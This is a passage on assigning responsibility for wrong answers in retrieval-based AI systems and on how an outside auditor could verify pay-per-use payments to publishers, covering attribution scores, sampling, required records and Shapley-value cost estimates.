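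Finding the document that caused a wrong answer doesn't establish who was at fault. In the earlier example of the misread date, removing document B might correct the answer, but the model made the mistake. If document B falsely states that the bridge opened in 1928, the model has repeated the source's error. The operator may still share responsibility for retrieving an unreliable page or presenting it without a warning. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the document influenced the answer, whether it supports the answer, and whether it is true. Contributive methods address only the first question, and corroborative methods address only the second.

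Showing that a source deceived deliberately requires evidence beyond its attribution score, because a newspaper that published an honest error would get the same score as an attacker who planted the same sentence. Even withholding payment could be unfair if the newspaper had already corrected the article and the operator was still using an old copy.

### What an outside auditor would need

Paying per use instead of per crawl makes payments more meaningful but harder to verify. A site owner can check a crawling bill against the site's own server records, and Cloudflare sees the requests that pass through its network. Neither can see how often an AI company uses a stored copy in its answers, and under Pay Per Use the AI company itself reports the usage it must pay for.

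An auditor could test some of this from outside by asking questions and counting citations. Suppose the auditor finds a publisher cited in 3% of 10,000 answers, but the operator reported 2%. The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the auditor's questions may differ from those of real users, and the auditor would miss uses without a citation. A reliable audit therefore has to start from a random sample of the operator's real answers, with personal information removed. The auditor, rather than the operator, should draw the sample.

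For each sampled answer, the auditor would need:

- the question, the system prompt and the exact text of every retrieved document, in its original order;
- the answer, its citations and the model version and settings that produced it;
- the contribution scores, with the utility function, the judge's instructions and any threshold;
- the revenue or fee assigned to the answer, and the payments that followed.

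The auditor would also need to run the same model with documents removed, because records alone can show that the operator applied its formula but not that the formula measures influence. The operator would have to keep old model versions available long enough for these tests, or let the auditor run the tests before retiring them. To see which document would be retrieved in place of a removed one, the auditor would need the database as it stood on the day of the answer. Testing for counterfactual credit attribution would take many runs of each question.

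An auditor could compute exact Shapley values for a sample of answers, even though doing so for every query would be too expensive. At $1.30 a question, 1,000 answers would cost about $1,300. Comparing the results with what the operator paid would show whether its cheaper rule consistently underpaid certain publishers. The comparison would still depend on the judge, so people should grade some of the answers as well.

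Publishing the full formula would help websites exploit it. An operator could instead give the auditor full access in confidence and give publishers enough information to challenge a payment: how many answers used their work, the share they earned, the threshold and the size of the pool. Google's participants currently get a monthly total and can't tell from it whether a fall in income came from fewer questions, a competitor's article or a change in the rule.
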